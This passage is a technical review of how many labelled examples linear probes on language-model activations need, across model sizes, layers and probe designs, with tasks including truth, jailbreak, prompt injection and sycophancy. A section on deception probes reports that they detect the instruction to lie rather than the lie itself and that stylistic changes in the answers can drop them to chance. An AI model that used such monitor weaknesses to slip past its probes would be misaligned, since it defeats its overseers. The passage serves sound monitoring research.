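If a wider vector needs more labels at a fixed separation, then discarding part of the vector should reduce the number needed. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculate when it does. In their model, the first stage applies principal component analysis to unlabelled data and keeps the $m$ of $p$ directions in which the data vary most. The second stage fits a linear regression to $n$ labelled examples using only those $m$ coordinates. The data have extra variance in one direction and equal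 variance in all others.

Keeping fewer directions loses some of the signal but reduces the noise in the fitted weights. The noise contributes an error proportional to

$$\frac{\min(m/n,\,1)}{|m/n - 1|}$$

With 2,000 labels, this factor is 0.05 for 100 retained directions, 1 for 1,000 and 19 for 1,900. It is largest when the number of directions is close to the number of labels. With more directions than labels it falls, to 0.32 for 8,192 directions, but the labels can no longer determine the weights in all of them, so part of the signal is lost.

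The theory predicts that a longer vector hurts when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce, provided the dominant direction is relevant to the task. Teams that train a probe on a large pretrained model are usually in this position. When unlabelled data are scarce too, there is not enough data in the first stage to identify which directions matter, so it is better to keep them all. With very many labels, there is little reason to drop any directions. Noisier labels favour a shorter vector, as does a closer match between the task and the dominant direction.

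For more labels than directions, there is an explicit threshold. Let $S$ be the squared length of the true weights divided by the variance of the label noise, and let $r$ be the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the dominant direction. With unlimited unlabelled data, dropping a few directions raises the error only if

$$n > p\left(1 + \frac{1}{S(1-r^2)}\right)$$

For $p = 8{,}192$, $S = 10$ and $r^2 = 0.9$, that means about 16,400 labels. With fewer, a somewhat shorter vector does better.

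This is compatible with Wu and Wei's results, because Njaradi and colleagues vary how many directions a probe keeps from one source of data, while moving to a larger model also changes what the directions contain. A probe on the 72B model can need fewer labels than one on the 0.5B model and still need more than a probe on a well-chosen shorter version of the 72B activations. Njaradi and colleagues' main formulas also assume regression without a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty already suppresses some of the noise, so shortening a penalised probe's vector may reduce the number of labels needed by less.

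Njaradi and colleagues tested the prediction on language models from the Pythia family, using linear probes that classify the sentiment of film reviews. With 2,000 labels, a shorter vector helped, and it helped more at later stages of pretraining, as predicted. With far more labels, the full vector was as good as any. But with about 100 labels, where the simple version of the prediction is strongest, the best vector was long again. They attribute this to a weak match between the task and the dominant directions. Their theory allows for that, but the explanation came after the result, and it doesn't give a team with 100 labels a rule for choosing a length in advance.

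They repeated the experiment on nine language tasks with Pythia models of 70 and 410 million parameters and found no systematic effect of model size on the best length. The larger of these models is only twice as wide as the smaller, and both are smaller than any model in Wu and Wei's main series. Running the same experiment on Qwen2.5, with each model's activations cut to the same 896 directions, would come much closer to separating the disadvantage of greater width from the benefits of size.

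## What in larger models could make concepts easier to read

A larger model differs from a smaller one in several ways at once, any of which could move the two classes further apart. It may store more facts. Predicting the next word better may require useful information to be in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may use one direction for a concept such as falsehood in every topic. Its longer vectors may let the features it represents overlap less. All four explanations could be true together, but they predict different results for the floor, the half-way point and models of equal width.

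### More knowledge

No number of labels can help a probe read a fact that the model never learned, so missing knowledge should mainly raise the floor. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the facts behind a set of statements, and its probe ranks all the statements about known facts correctly. The floor then depends on how the probe scores the rest:

- If unknown statements score in the middle, between the known true and known false ones, the probe goes wrong only when it compares two unknown statements, and then half the time. The floor is $(1-k)^2/2$.
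- If unknown statements score as high or as low as known ones at random, the floor is $(1-k)/2$.

On Truth, the fitted error floor of the all-layer probe is 0.171 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.058 for the largest. If these errors came only from facts the model hasn't learned, the share of learned facts would have to rise from 42% to 66% if the probe gives statements of unlearned facts middling scores, or from 66% to 88% if it gives them random scores. Either rise is plausible. Asking the models about each fact could test this, but Wu and Wei do not report doing so.

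Missing knowledge should also slow learning, but not by enough to explain the measured 34-fold drop in the half-way point. In the Gaussian example of the previous section, training examples that carry no signal multiply the difference between the class averages by $k$ and leave the noise unchanged, so each label counts as only $k^2$ labels. A rise in knowledge from 42% to 66% would lower the half-way point by a factor of 2.5, and a rise from 66% to 88% by a factor of 1.8.

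The differences between tasks also count against knowledge as the main cause. General harm takes common sense but no obscure facts, as in telling counterfeit notes from stage money, yet the floor falls faster on it than on Truth. Each doubling of model size multiplies the floor by 0.75 on General harm and by 0.86 on Truth. From the smallest model to the largest, the floor falls by a factor of 7.8 on General harm and 2.9 on Truth. Sycophancy was filtered for facts that a small model appeared to know, which should have flattened the trend if knowledge were the main cause, yet the floor falls as steeply as on General harm. The filter was weak, so this second comparison deserves less weight.

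A better test puts everything the model needs in the prompt, so that it doesn't need stored knowledge. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models a prompt that paired six entities with six tasks at random, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the entities. They then used a linear probe on a middle layer to identify the task paired with that entity. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

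Probes on the models with 160 and 410 million parameters ended at or barely above that rate, while those on the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters reached 65% to 71%. So size made a large difference even where there was nothing to know, but almost all of the gain came below one billion parameters. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not measure how many labels each size needs.

### Better next-word prediction

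A language model gives each possible next word $w$ a score by multiplying its final activation $x$ by a vector of weights $u_w$. Apart from any constant terms, the odds between two words $a$ and $b$ are therefore

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot x$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activation values, which is what a linear probe computes. Suppose the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. If the review is followed by "This film was", a model that predicts well must give different odds of "great" versus "awful" after a positive review than after a negative one. The weights $u_{\text{great}} - u_{\text{awful}}$ then form a working probe without any labelled examples.

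*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) formalizes this idea as a theorem about classification tasks that can be rewritten as sentence completion. If a model's cross-entropy loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, a linear classifier on its features can solve such a task with an error whose upper bound is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. Larger models usually have lower loss, so this bound should be lower for them.

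The theorem concerns the best linear classifier, not the number of labels needed to find it. It could explain a lower floor but doesn't directly explain the half-way point.

Better prediction is also most relevant to the final layer, where the model makes its prediction, but probes on Truth work best in earlier layers. Moving the last-token probe from the final layer to its best one lowered the error by 0.084 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by only 0.018 in the largest. Size therefore helped the final layer more than the best one, as one would expect if better prediction were responsible, but something else has to make the earlier layers readable.

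Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, compared a grammar probe with the models' own sentence probabilities in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe used the difference between the average activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, at the last token of the final layer. They trained it on examples from the linguistics literature and tested it on 67 sets of sentence pairs, each covering one kind of grammatical error. For each pair, they recorded whether the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher and whether the model gave it a higher probability.

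In small models, the probabilities identified the grammatical sentence more often than the probe did, by up to 13.4 percentage points. The gap narrowed as models grew, and in some large models the probe did better, by up to 6.9 points. The probe's accuracy therefore improved more with model size than prediction did. One possible reason is that a sentence's probability combines the predictions at all of its words, while the probe uses only the last activation. A small model may have detected an error in the middle of a sentence but not retained that information until the full stop.

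Buckmann and Hill compared two Llama 2 models and found the opposite mismatch, in which the larger model gave better answers but the probe did not improve. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on error. Together, they make it unlikely that readability depends only on how well a model answers or predicts.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a probe can succeed where the model's own answer is wrong. Early in the pretraining of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe was right in 75 of the 330 cases the model got wrong. At the end of pretraining, it was right in 225 of 272. The information the probe uses may still be present in the model's output, because the scores for all the candidate answers can be informative even when the model ranks a wrong one highest. In a separate test, they trained one classifier on the final activations and another on the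 scores of all the candidates. On the finished model's errors, they detected no advantage for the classifier trained on activations.

### Directions shared across topics

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark proposed from their work on true and false statements that larger models develop more general abstractions and represent them linearly. A small model might represent false statements about birthplaces along one direction and false statements about employers along another, so a probe would need labelled examples of each. If a larger model uses one direction for every kind of falsehood, each labelled example also helps the probe classify statements on topics it has not seen.

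The Gaussian example shows roughly how many labels a shared direction could save. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the directions for any two topics, so $c=1$ means that they share one direction and $c=0$ means that they are orthogonal. A probe trained on many topics learns mostly the shared part, so on a new topic it works as if the distance between the classes were $\sqrt c\,s$ instead of $s$. For a target well above the floor, the number of labels needed is proportional to the inverse fourth power of that distance, and therefore to $1/c^2$, so doubling the cosine would cut it to a quarter.

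Li and Kim's probes allow a test of this mechanism. They trained a probe on each of 40 of their sets and tested it on all 40. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a clear margin. At the last token, 8% of the combinations of training and test set succeeded in the smallest Pythia model, compared with 94% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Model size accounted for 59% of the variation in this success rate.

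Probes were still more accurate on the kind of error they had trained on, by an average of 6.6% at the last token and 14% at the word where the error appears. This advantage was greatest in small and mid-sized models, so probes on larger models lost less accuracy when tested on another kind of error, as the shared-direction explanation predicts. But Li and Kim did not vary the number of labels by model. They trained their probes on 1,600 sentences by default, and label savings would be easiest to see with far fewer.

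Of Wu and Wei's six tasks, Truth is the one where shared directions should matter most, because its test covers types of fact that are missing from the training data. When they fitted the exponent freely, the all-layer probe's half-way point was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 0.51 on Truth, and to powers between 0.12 and 0.40 on the other five tasks. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the half-way point therefore falls by a factor of about 13 on Truth and 2 to 7 on the others. Truth also needs more factual knowledge than most of the other tasks, so either shared directions or larger models' greater knowledge could explain the steeper fall.

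The results from Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models and Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam probes give less support to the idea that larger models generalise better to new kinds of text.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a modest advantage for larger models. They trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could cause serious harm, then tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical dialogues. The average AUROC was 0.887 on an 8B Llama model, 0.913 on a 27B Gemma model and 0.916 on a 70B Llama model. The larger Llama model was almost nine times the size of the smaller one, and its error (1 − AUROC) was about a quarter lower. These were attention probes, not linear ones, and three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

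### Less interference between features

Superposition is when a model represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a squared cosine of $1/d$ on average, so features tend to overlap less when the vector is longer.

This changes the Gaussian example in an important way. There, every new direction brought its own noise, and a wider vector cost labels. Suppose instead that the noise comes from $K$ other features of typical strength $a$, pointing in random directions, while the two class means lie at a distance of 1 from their midpoint. The total noise $Ka^2$ does not depend on $d$. It spreads evenly over the $d$ directions, with variance $Ka^2/d$ in each, so the separation in units of noise is

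$$s = \sqrt{\frac{d}{K a^2}}$$

When the classes lie far apart, the number of labels for a given accuracy is proportional to $d/s^4$. Substituting for $s$ gives

$$n \;\propto\; \frac{K^2a^4}{d}$$

Doubling the vector's length should halve the number of labels a probe needs. When Wu and Wei fitted the number of labels against vector length instead of parameter count, they got an exponent of 0.93, close to the calculated value of 1.

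The agreement holds only if the classes are widely separated, but the last-token probe's floor on the smallest Qwen2.5 model implied a separation of only 0.45. Interference alone would raise that to 1.36 on the largest model, whose vectors have 9.1 times as many dimensions. With these separations, the full formula predicts that the half-way point falls by a factor of only 2.4, far less than Wu and Wei measured. If the floor understates the separation because the model doesn't know some of the facts, the predicted factor would be closer to 9.

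The calculation also keeps the number of active features, $K$, fixed. A larger model probably represents more of them, and if $K$ grew as fast as the width $d$, a probe would need more labels in wider models rather than fewer.

### Models with equal depth or equal width

Comparing models that match in one respect can rule out some causes. Wu and Wei found three pairs with the same number of layers: Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, and Qwen3.5 4B and 9B. With the most labels, the larger model's error over the six tasks was on average 30% lower with the all-layer probe and about 40% lower with the last-token probe. The floor law predicts almost the same reductions from the parameter counts alone. A lower floor therefore doesn't require extra layers.

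Larger models also need fewer labels. To reach an error of 0.20 with the all-layer probe, the 1.5B model in Qwen2.5 needs between 1.8 times (on Truth) and 8.8 times (on Policy violation) as many labels as the 7B model. On Truth, the half-way point drops from 395 labels to 99 with the last-token probe, but barely changes with the all-layer probe (2,036 and 2,132). The all-layer probe therefore needs fewer labels on Truth with the 7B model only because its floor is lower. The number of layers may thus affect how soon an all-layer probe learns, even if it does not determine its floor.

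The 14B and 32B models in Qwen2.5 provide the reverse comparison, with equal width but different depth. If width alone determined the need for labels, the two should need equally many. For the all-layer probe and a target error of 0.10, they do not:

| Task | Labels, 14B | Labels, 32B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 460 | 350 | 1.3 |
| Policy violation | 150,000 | 110,000 | 1.4 |
| Truth | 17,000 | 9,900 | 1.7 |
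| Sycophancy | 2,100 | 1,100 | 1.9 |
| Prompt injection | 5,300 | 2,400 | 2.2 |
| Jailbreak | 96,000 | 29,000 | 3.3 |

The 32B model needs fewer labels on all six tasks, which is evidence against width being the only cause. However, the all-layer probe also reads a third more activations on the 32B model. The last-token probe avoids that problem, and its half-way points on Truth are nearly equal for the two models, which fits the interference explanation. The target of 0.10 is also strict, so a lower floor could explain much of the reduction in labels shown in the table.

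Wu and Wei also predicted the all-layer probe's error on a model left out of the fit, using one property at a time. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.24 with parameter count or vector length, and 1.34 with number of layers. On Truth alone, vector length did slightly better than parameter count (1.17 against 1.21), but the difference is too small to show which matters more.

### The same model at different stages of training

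Intermediate versions of one model separate the effect of training from that of architecture, because the number of parameters, the width and the depth all stay the same. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on such versions of OLMo-3 for the Truth task. These are the errors with a million labels:

| Stage of pretraining | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
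| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of the second stage | 0.105 | not reported |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Training more than halved the 7B model's error. Vector length cannot account for this, so interference could explain the drop only if it depends on how well a model arranges its features as well as on how much room it has. Greater knowledge, better prediction and more abstract directions could all explain the drop, since each probably develops during pretraining.

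Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that probe accuracy rose during pretraining in the Pythia models with at least one billion parameters, but they saw no clear rise in the two smaller models. More training may therefore not help if a model is too small for the task.

Further training after pretraining had an even clearer effect on the need for labels. With 1,000 labels, the last-token probe's error was 0.21 on the base OLMo-3 7B model, between 0.14 and 0.16 on the 7B versions trained to act as assistants, and 0.15 on the base 32B model. A probe trained on a million labels has a lower error, and 1,000 labels were enough to achieve 84% to 89% of that improvement over chance on the assistant versions, compared with 75% on the base 7B model and 82% on the base 32B model. By this measure, training the 7B model as an assistant reduced the need for labels at least as much as moving to a base model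 more than four times as large.

Assistant training is unlikely to have taught the model many obscure facts, and it did not lengthen the vectors. It may have made truth easier to read in general. Alternatively, the effect may be specific to the token that Wu and Wei's last-token probe reads, a formatting token just before the assistant's reply. An assistant model must determine how to answer at that point, so it has a use for information there that a base model mostly lacks.

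### Unequal gains across concepts

How much size helps depends on the concept and even on the source of the labels. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. They used a set of programming problems and 500 mathematics questions from each of two collections. They measured the rank correlation $\rho$ between predicted and actual difficulty, and fitted a power law to the gap $1-\rho$.

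| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Exponent | Gap after each doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Human results | 0.066 | 0.96 of its former value |
| Mathematics contests | Human results | 0.045 | 0.97 |
| School mathematics | Results of language models | 0.020 | 0.99 |

The fits for mathematics were loose, with model size explaining 40% of the variation on contest problems and 12% on school problems. Some of the trend may also come from how Lugoloobi and Russell selected the probes. They tried every layer and several token positions, and reported the best result for each model. A larger model usually has more layers, so its best result was chosen from more probes.

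The human and model-derived scores were for different problems, so the source of the labels may not be the only reason for the contrast. If the label source is the reason, making concepts easier to read cannot make up for labels that measure something the model does not represent consistently.

These exponents are much smaller than Wu and Wei's, but the two sets aren't comparable because one describes a gap in rank correlation and the other describes probe error. These exponents also don't measure how many labels a larger model saves. Like the studies of grammar, binding and high-stakes conversations, this one reports each model's accuracy without a learning curve for each size. In all four studies, larger models may do better only because their probes would make fewer errors even with unlimited labels.

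### A theory of label savings

Most theories of pretrained models cannot explain why a better one would reach its floor sooner. According to Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, they typically bound the error by

$$m^{-\alpha} + n^{-\beta}$$

where $m$ is the number of pretraining examples and $n$ the number of labelled ones. More pretraining reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The additive scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues has the same limitation.

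Fukuchi and colleagues' alternative, presented at the AISTATS conference, splits the pretrained model into two fixed parts. A feature extractor $g_e$ processes the input, and a head $g_h$ produces the output. A small trainable function $g_a$, the adapter, goes between them:

$$f(x) = g_h\big(g_a(g_e(x))\big)$$

Labels train only the adapter. The central assumption is that some adapter from a given class brings $f$ close to the correct function. A second assumption limits the complexity of that class through a number $\beta$, which is higher for simpler classes. The head must also be smooth, and the noise in the outcomes must not be too extreme. With the smoothest kind of head that the theory allows, the squared error is then at most of order

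$$n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+1}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For $\beta = 1$ the exponent is $-2/3$, and a tenfold reduction in error takes about 32 times as many labels. For $\beta = 2$ it is $-4/5$, and the same reduction takes about 18 times as many. If more pretraining makes a simpler adapter sufficient, it therefore reduces the number of labels needed.

This explanation depends mostly on whether pretraining leads to simpler adapters. Fukuchi and colleagues prove that simpler adapters need fewer labelled examples, but not that pretraining produces such adapters, and they leave open which training method would. Their experiments give some evidence that it happens. A 68-million-parameter image network did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million parameters needed a deeper one. But the experiments vary the number of parameters, whereas the theory varies the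 amount of pretraining data. Wu and Wei's comparison of OLMo-3 versions is closer to the theory than their comparison of Qwen2.5 sizes.

Fukuchi and colleagues do not discuss linear probes in their main text. One can fit a probe into their framework by treating the weighted sum as the adapter and the function that turns it into a probability as the head, but the theory then no longer explains why model size would matter. A weighted sum over $d$ numbers meets the definition of simplicity for every value of $\beta$, so the bound approaches $1/n$ for small and large models alike, and any difference between them is confined to an unspecified constant.

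The theory's central assumption is also that the best adapter's error shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, while the error of a probe on a small model may level off well above the best possible error. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect label savings from training adapters of varying depth, but it does not explain why the same linear probe needs fewer labels on a larger model.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

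Each of the four explanations involves a difference between small and large models. An experiment could remove one of these differences at a time and measure how many fewer labels a probe on the larger model still needs.

| Explanation | How to make the models equal | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | Use only facts that both models answer correctly in a prompt | The saving disappears |
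| Better next-word prediction | Compare versions with the same pretraining loss | The saving disappears |
| Shared directions | Train and test within one type of fact | The saving shrinks, and remains across types |
| Less interference | Compare models with the same vector length | The saving disappears |

These steps would have to be combined. A large model with the same pretraining loss as a small one is from early in its training and may have learned fewer facts, so the comparison also requires the filter for known facts. The experiment should estimate the half-way point as well as the floor, because the explanations differ most on how quickly a probe learns.

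Comparing models by width is the expensive part. Developers usually make models wider and deeper together, so isolating width would require pretraining pairs of models with equal parameter counts but different shapes. Small models might be enough, although the binding results suggest that some concepts only become readable at around a billion parameters.

The remaining tests need little new computation. With a million labels, OLMo-3 7B at the end of its second training stage and OLMo-3 32B at the end of its first have almost the same error on Truth, 0.105 and 0.103. Comparing their full learning curves would show whether the larger model still needs fewer labels when both models end at about the same error. Repeating the comparison using only facts that both models know would then show how much of any remaining difference comes from differences in what they know.

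## How probe design, task and training data change the number of labels

Changing the probe or the task can alter the number of labels needed as much as changing the model. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing the all-layer probe with the last-token probe lowers the half-way point on Truth from 2,132 labels to 99. Under Wu and Wei's square-root rule, the same reduction would require a model more than 450 times as large. The task matters about as much. To reach an error of 0.20, a probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needs 600 labels on General harm, not many more than the 480 needed on Truth with the largest model.

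### One token or every token

Wu and Wei scored the last-token and all-layer probes on the same test statements from Truth. With few labels, the last-token probe had the higher AUROC on all seven Qwen2.5 models. Its largest lead was 0.28, on the 72B model with 32 labels. With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models.

| Model | Half-way point, last-token | Half-way point, all-layer | Ratio | Lowest tested label count at which the all-layer probe leads |
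|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1,788 | 8,177 | 4.6 | 31,623 |
| 1.5B | 395 | 2,036 | 5.2 | 31,623 |
| 3B | 127 | 975 | 7.7 | 31,623 |
| 7B | 99 | 2,132 | 22 | 31,623 |
| 14B | 65 | 846 | 13 | 10,000 |
| 32B | 63 | 1,356 | 22 | 10,000 |
| 72B | 15 | 243 | 16 | 10,000 |

The last-token probe probably starts ahead because it has less to learn. By the last token, the model has processed the whole statement, and the probe only has to find the right direction in one activation. The all-layer probe also has to learn which layers and tokens matter. In the statement about Bruce Darnell's military service, every token before the branch is the same in the true and false versions, so those tokens can't help tell them apart. The all-layer probe scores a text by its highest smoothed token score, so a few stray high scores can make a true statement look false. Its weak penalty on large weights may also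 contribute. Wu and Wei did not test these causes separately.

With many labels, the all-layer probe can learn to use information that never reaches the last token. Small models may lose more information before the last token, which would explain why the all-layer probe has a clear advantage on the 0.5B model and almost none on the 72B model.

The number of labels the simpler probe saves depends on the target error. On the 72B model, the last-token probe needs about 50 labels to reach an error of 0.20 according to the fitted formula, compared with the 480 measured for the all-layer probe. For an error of 0.10, it needs about 700, compared with 2,900. On the 0.5B model, the last-token probe still has an error of about 0.26 with a million labels, so only the all-layer probe reaches 0.20.

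Probe design also changes how much model size matters. When Wu and Wei let the exponent on size vary, it was 0.80 for the last-token probe on Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for the all-layer probe. Doubling the model's size therefore makes each label as useful as 1.7 labels on the smaller model with the last-token probe, and 1.4 with the all-layer probe. From the smallest model to the largest, the half-way point falls 119-fold with the last-token probe and 34-fold with the all-layer probe.

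These ratios apply to Qwen2.5. At equal model size, the all-layer probe's fitted half-way point is 11 times the last-token probe's in Qwen2.5, about 5 times in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3, and 3 times in Ministral-3. In Gemma-4 it is only 1.1 times as high, so a team using that family would save few labels by switching to the last-token probe.

### Predicting where the curves cross

A team could choose a probe design for a large model in advance by predicting each design's learning curve from smaller models. Wu and Wei fitted their laws to the five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B and predicted both learning curves for the 32B model on Truth. They predicted floors of 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the last-token probe. They also predicted that the curves would cross at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100.

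This agreement is closer than the accuracy of the curves would suggest. Wu and Wei tested no label counts between 3,162 and 10,000, so they had to interpolate the measured crossing. Any predicted crossing in that range would have led to the right choice of probe at all ten label counts they tested. The all-layer law also fits the 32B model badly at 3,162 labels, just below the crossing.

In a wider test, Wu and Wei drew 200 random combinations of model and label count from all six tasks, using only models with at least three smaller relatives. Choosing a probe with the laws gave the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of the combinations. The success rate was 68% for a fixed rule of using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above that, and 61% for always using the all-layer probe. When the laws led to the wrong choice, the extra error averaged only 0.006.

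### Layers, token positions and sparse features

A last-token probe's error depends on the layer it reads. On Truth, Wu and Wei found the best layer about two thirds to four fifths of the way through every Qwen2.5 model, for example layer 19 of 28 in the 7B model and layer 64 of 80 in the 72B model. Probes on the first layer were close to chance, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48, and the error rose after the best layer.

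More labels cannot make up for a poor choice of layer. With 100,000 labels on the 7B model, moving from the last layer to the best one lowered the error by 0.049. According to the fitted curve, unlimited labels would lower it by only about 0.006. The choice of layer therefore mainly affects the error that remains however many labels are used. This choice matters less in larger models.

Wu and Wei also compared two probes that read different token positions from a single layer. One read only the last token, and the other, a more flexible attention probe, read the last 64. With 100 labels, the last-token probe had the lower error, by 0.028 on the 1.5B model, 0.057 on the 7B model and 0.065 on the 32B model. The attention probe needed fewer labels to overtake it on larger models, taking the lead at 3,162 labels on the 1.5B model, 1,000 on the 7B model and 316 on the 32B model.

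On the 32B model, reading more tokens starts to help at about 300 labels, but the all-layer probe needs about 9,100 to overtake the last-token probe. It probably needs more labels mostly because it reads every layer, or because of how it is trained, and less because it reads many tokens. Between those two label counts, the attention probe on one layer looks like the best of the three designs, although Wu and Wei scored it on a smaller test set. Adding weights to a last-token probe did not help.

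Another approach is to change the probe's inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. If one of those features already matched the property of interest, a probe would need only enough labels to find it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* under four difficult conditions, including scarce labels. Probes on sparse features did better on some datasets, but combining them with ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve on combining ordinary classifiers alone, so sparse autoencoders are not a reliable way to reduce the number of labels needed.

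### Tasks that leave no room for a size trend

Many public safety datasets are too easy to show whether larger models need fewer labels. Wu and Wei trained probes on 26 of them with the 7B Qwen2.5 model. For 14 datasets, they could also score a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00, so the wording alone revealed much of the label. With only 32 labels, the all-layer probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on seven of the 14 datasets. With the most labels available (at most 31,623), its AUROC was between 0.898 and 1.000 on all 14.

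If a 7B model already has an error below 0.10 with 32 labels, a larger model can save at most 32 labels at that target. The larger model could still lower the error, for example from 0.05 to 0.02, and the other seven datasets left some room for a difference in labels. Wu and Wei infer that the public datasets would hide a size trend, but they did not measure this because they ran only one model on them.

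Wu and Wei's minimal pairs make such shortcuts rarer but don't remove them all. Truth's test set includes statements about people's given names. One true statement gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as Gen'ichi, and its false counterpart gives Angelo, so the spelling alone suggests the answer. A classifier that looked at one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on another type of fact. Wu and Wei kept both types of fact in the test set.

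Wrong labels can also hide a size trend, by setting a floor that no model can get below. Suppose that a random share $\eta$ of the test labels in each class is wrong, and that a probe ranks all texts perfectly by their true class. In a comparison between a "positive" and a "negative" text, the probe is right if both labels are correct. If exactly one label is wrong, both texts truly belong to the same class, and the result is a coin toss. The AUROC is therefore

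$$(1-\eta)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 2\eta(1-\eta) = 1-\eta$$

and the probe error is $\eta$. With 5% wrong labels, even a perfect probe has an error of 0.05.

Label noise may partly explain why model size helps least on Policy violation. The labels for this task combine human votes, categories from the source datasets and judgements by language models, and Wu and Wei consider them likely to be noisier than those of the other tasks. In Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3, each doubling of model size lowers the all-layer probe's error on Policy violation by only 3% to 5%, compared with 25% on General harm in Qwen2.5.

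### Deception probes on Gemma 3

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested linear probes on four instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A system prompt told each model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and a probe read the last token of the answer. With about 1,200 training examples, probes were almost perfect on this task at every model size. The AUROC on new examples was 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000, from the smallest model to the largest. Kumar did not vary the number of labels, and with errors this low, results from a single training size cannot show whether larger models need fewer labels.

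The wording of the answers revealed little about their labels, unlike in the public safety datasets. A classifier given only the text had an AUROC of at most about 0.56. But the honest and deceptive examples had different system prompts, which can affect the model's activations. Kumar warns that a probe could learn to detect these differences instead of deception, and that all existing deception benchmarks have this limitation.

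One of Kumar's own checks supports the warning. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. On the 4B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 for examples where the model lied and 0.999 for those where it answered correctly. On the 27B model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. So the probe detects the instruction to deceive, or an intention that the instruction produces, whether or not the answer is false. Detecting an instruction in the prompt is much easier than the Truth task.

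The near-perfect scores also depended on the style of the answers. Kumar tested the probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. Probes trained only on plain answers did much worse on these styles. Those on larger models lost more accuracy, and the 27B model's probe fell to chance. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data for the 4B and 27B models. On the four styles left out of training, the mean AUROC was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B.

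More varied training data made a very large difference on the 27B model, and the gap between the two model sizes nearly disappeared. The varied data did not remove the confound, because system prompts still separated the two classes in every style.

In the larger models, labels for one kind of deception were a poor substitute for labels for another. Kumar trained probes on role-play deception and tested them on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. The AUROC was 0.80 at 1B, 0.85 at 4B, 0.43 at 12B and 0.22 at 27B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. These results conflict with the idea, supported by Li and Kim's results on grammar, that larger models share one direction across topics. The conflict is hard to interpret because a different set of system prompts could also reverse the ranking.

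The best layer for the deception probes ranged from 31% to 97% of the way through the model, with no regular relation to model size. When many layers give nearly perfect scores, which one scores highest is largely due to chance. The narrow range that Wu and Wei found on Truth may therefore not apply to easier tasks.

### Whether one kind of example covers another

Checkervarty directly measured how far one kind of example can replace another. He trained probes for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The training conversations came from four language models, and he trained each probe on eight random draws at every training size. He tested the probes on 14 datasets, four for each of the first two properties and six for the third, and treated each dataset as one kind of conversation. For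 instruction-following, the kinds included needless refusals, answers based on an outdated document and replies that contradicted their source.

With up to 590 training conversations, the median probe for high-stakes situations or harmful replies reached half of its total gain in AUROC by 22 examples, while the median probe for instruction-following needed 164. An experiment to find out why used separate probes for each test dataset, trained on only examples of the kind that matched that dataset, on the full mixture, or on the mixture without the matching kind. This was repeated with real examples from the same sources as the test data.

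| Property and source of examples | Examples for half the gain, matching kind only | Examples for half the gain, full mixture | Share of the gain without the matching kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, synthetic | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 95% |
| Harmful reply, synthetic | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Harmful reply, real | 9 | 20 | 76% |
| Instruction-following, synthetic | 11 | 117 | 67% |
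| Instruction-following, real | 17 | 75 | 51% |

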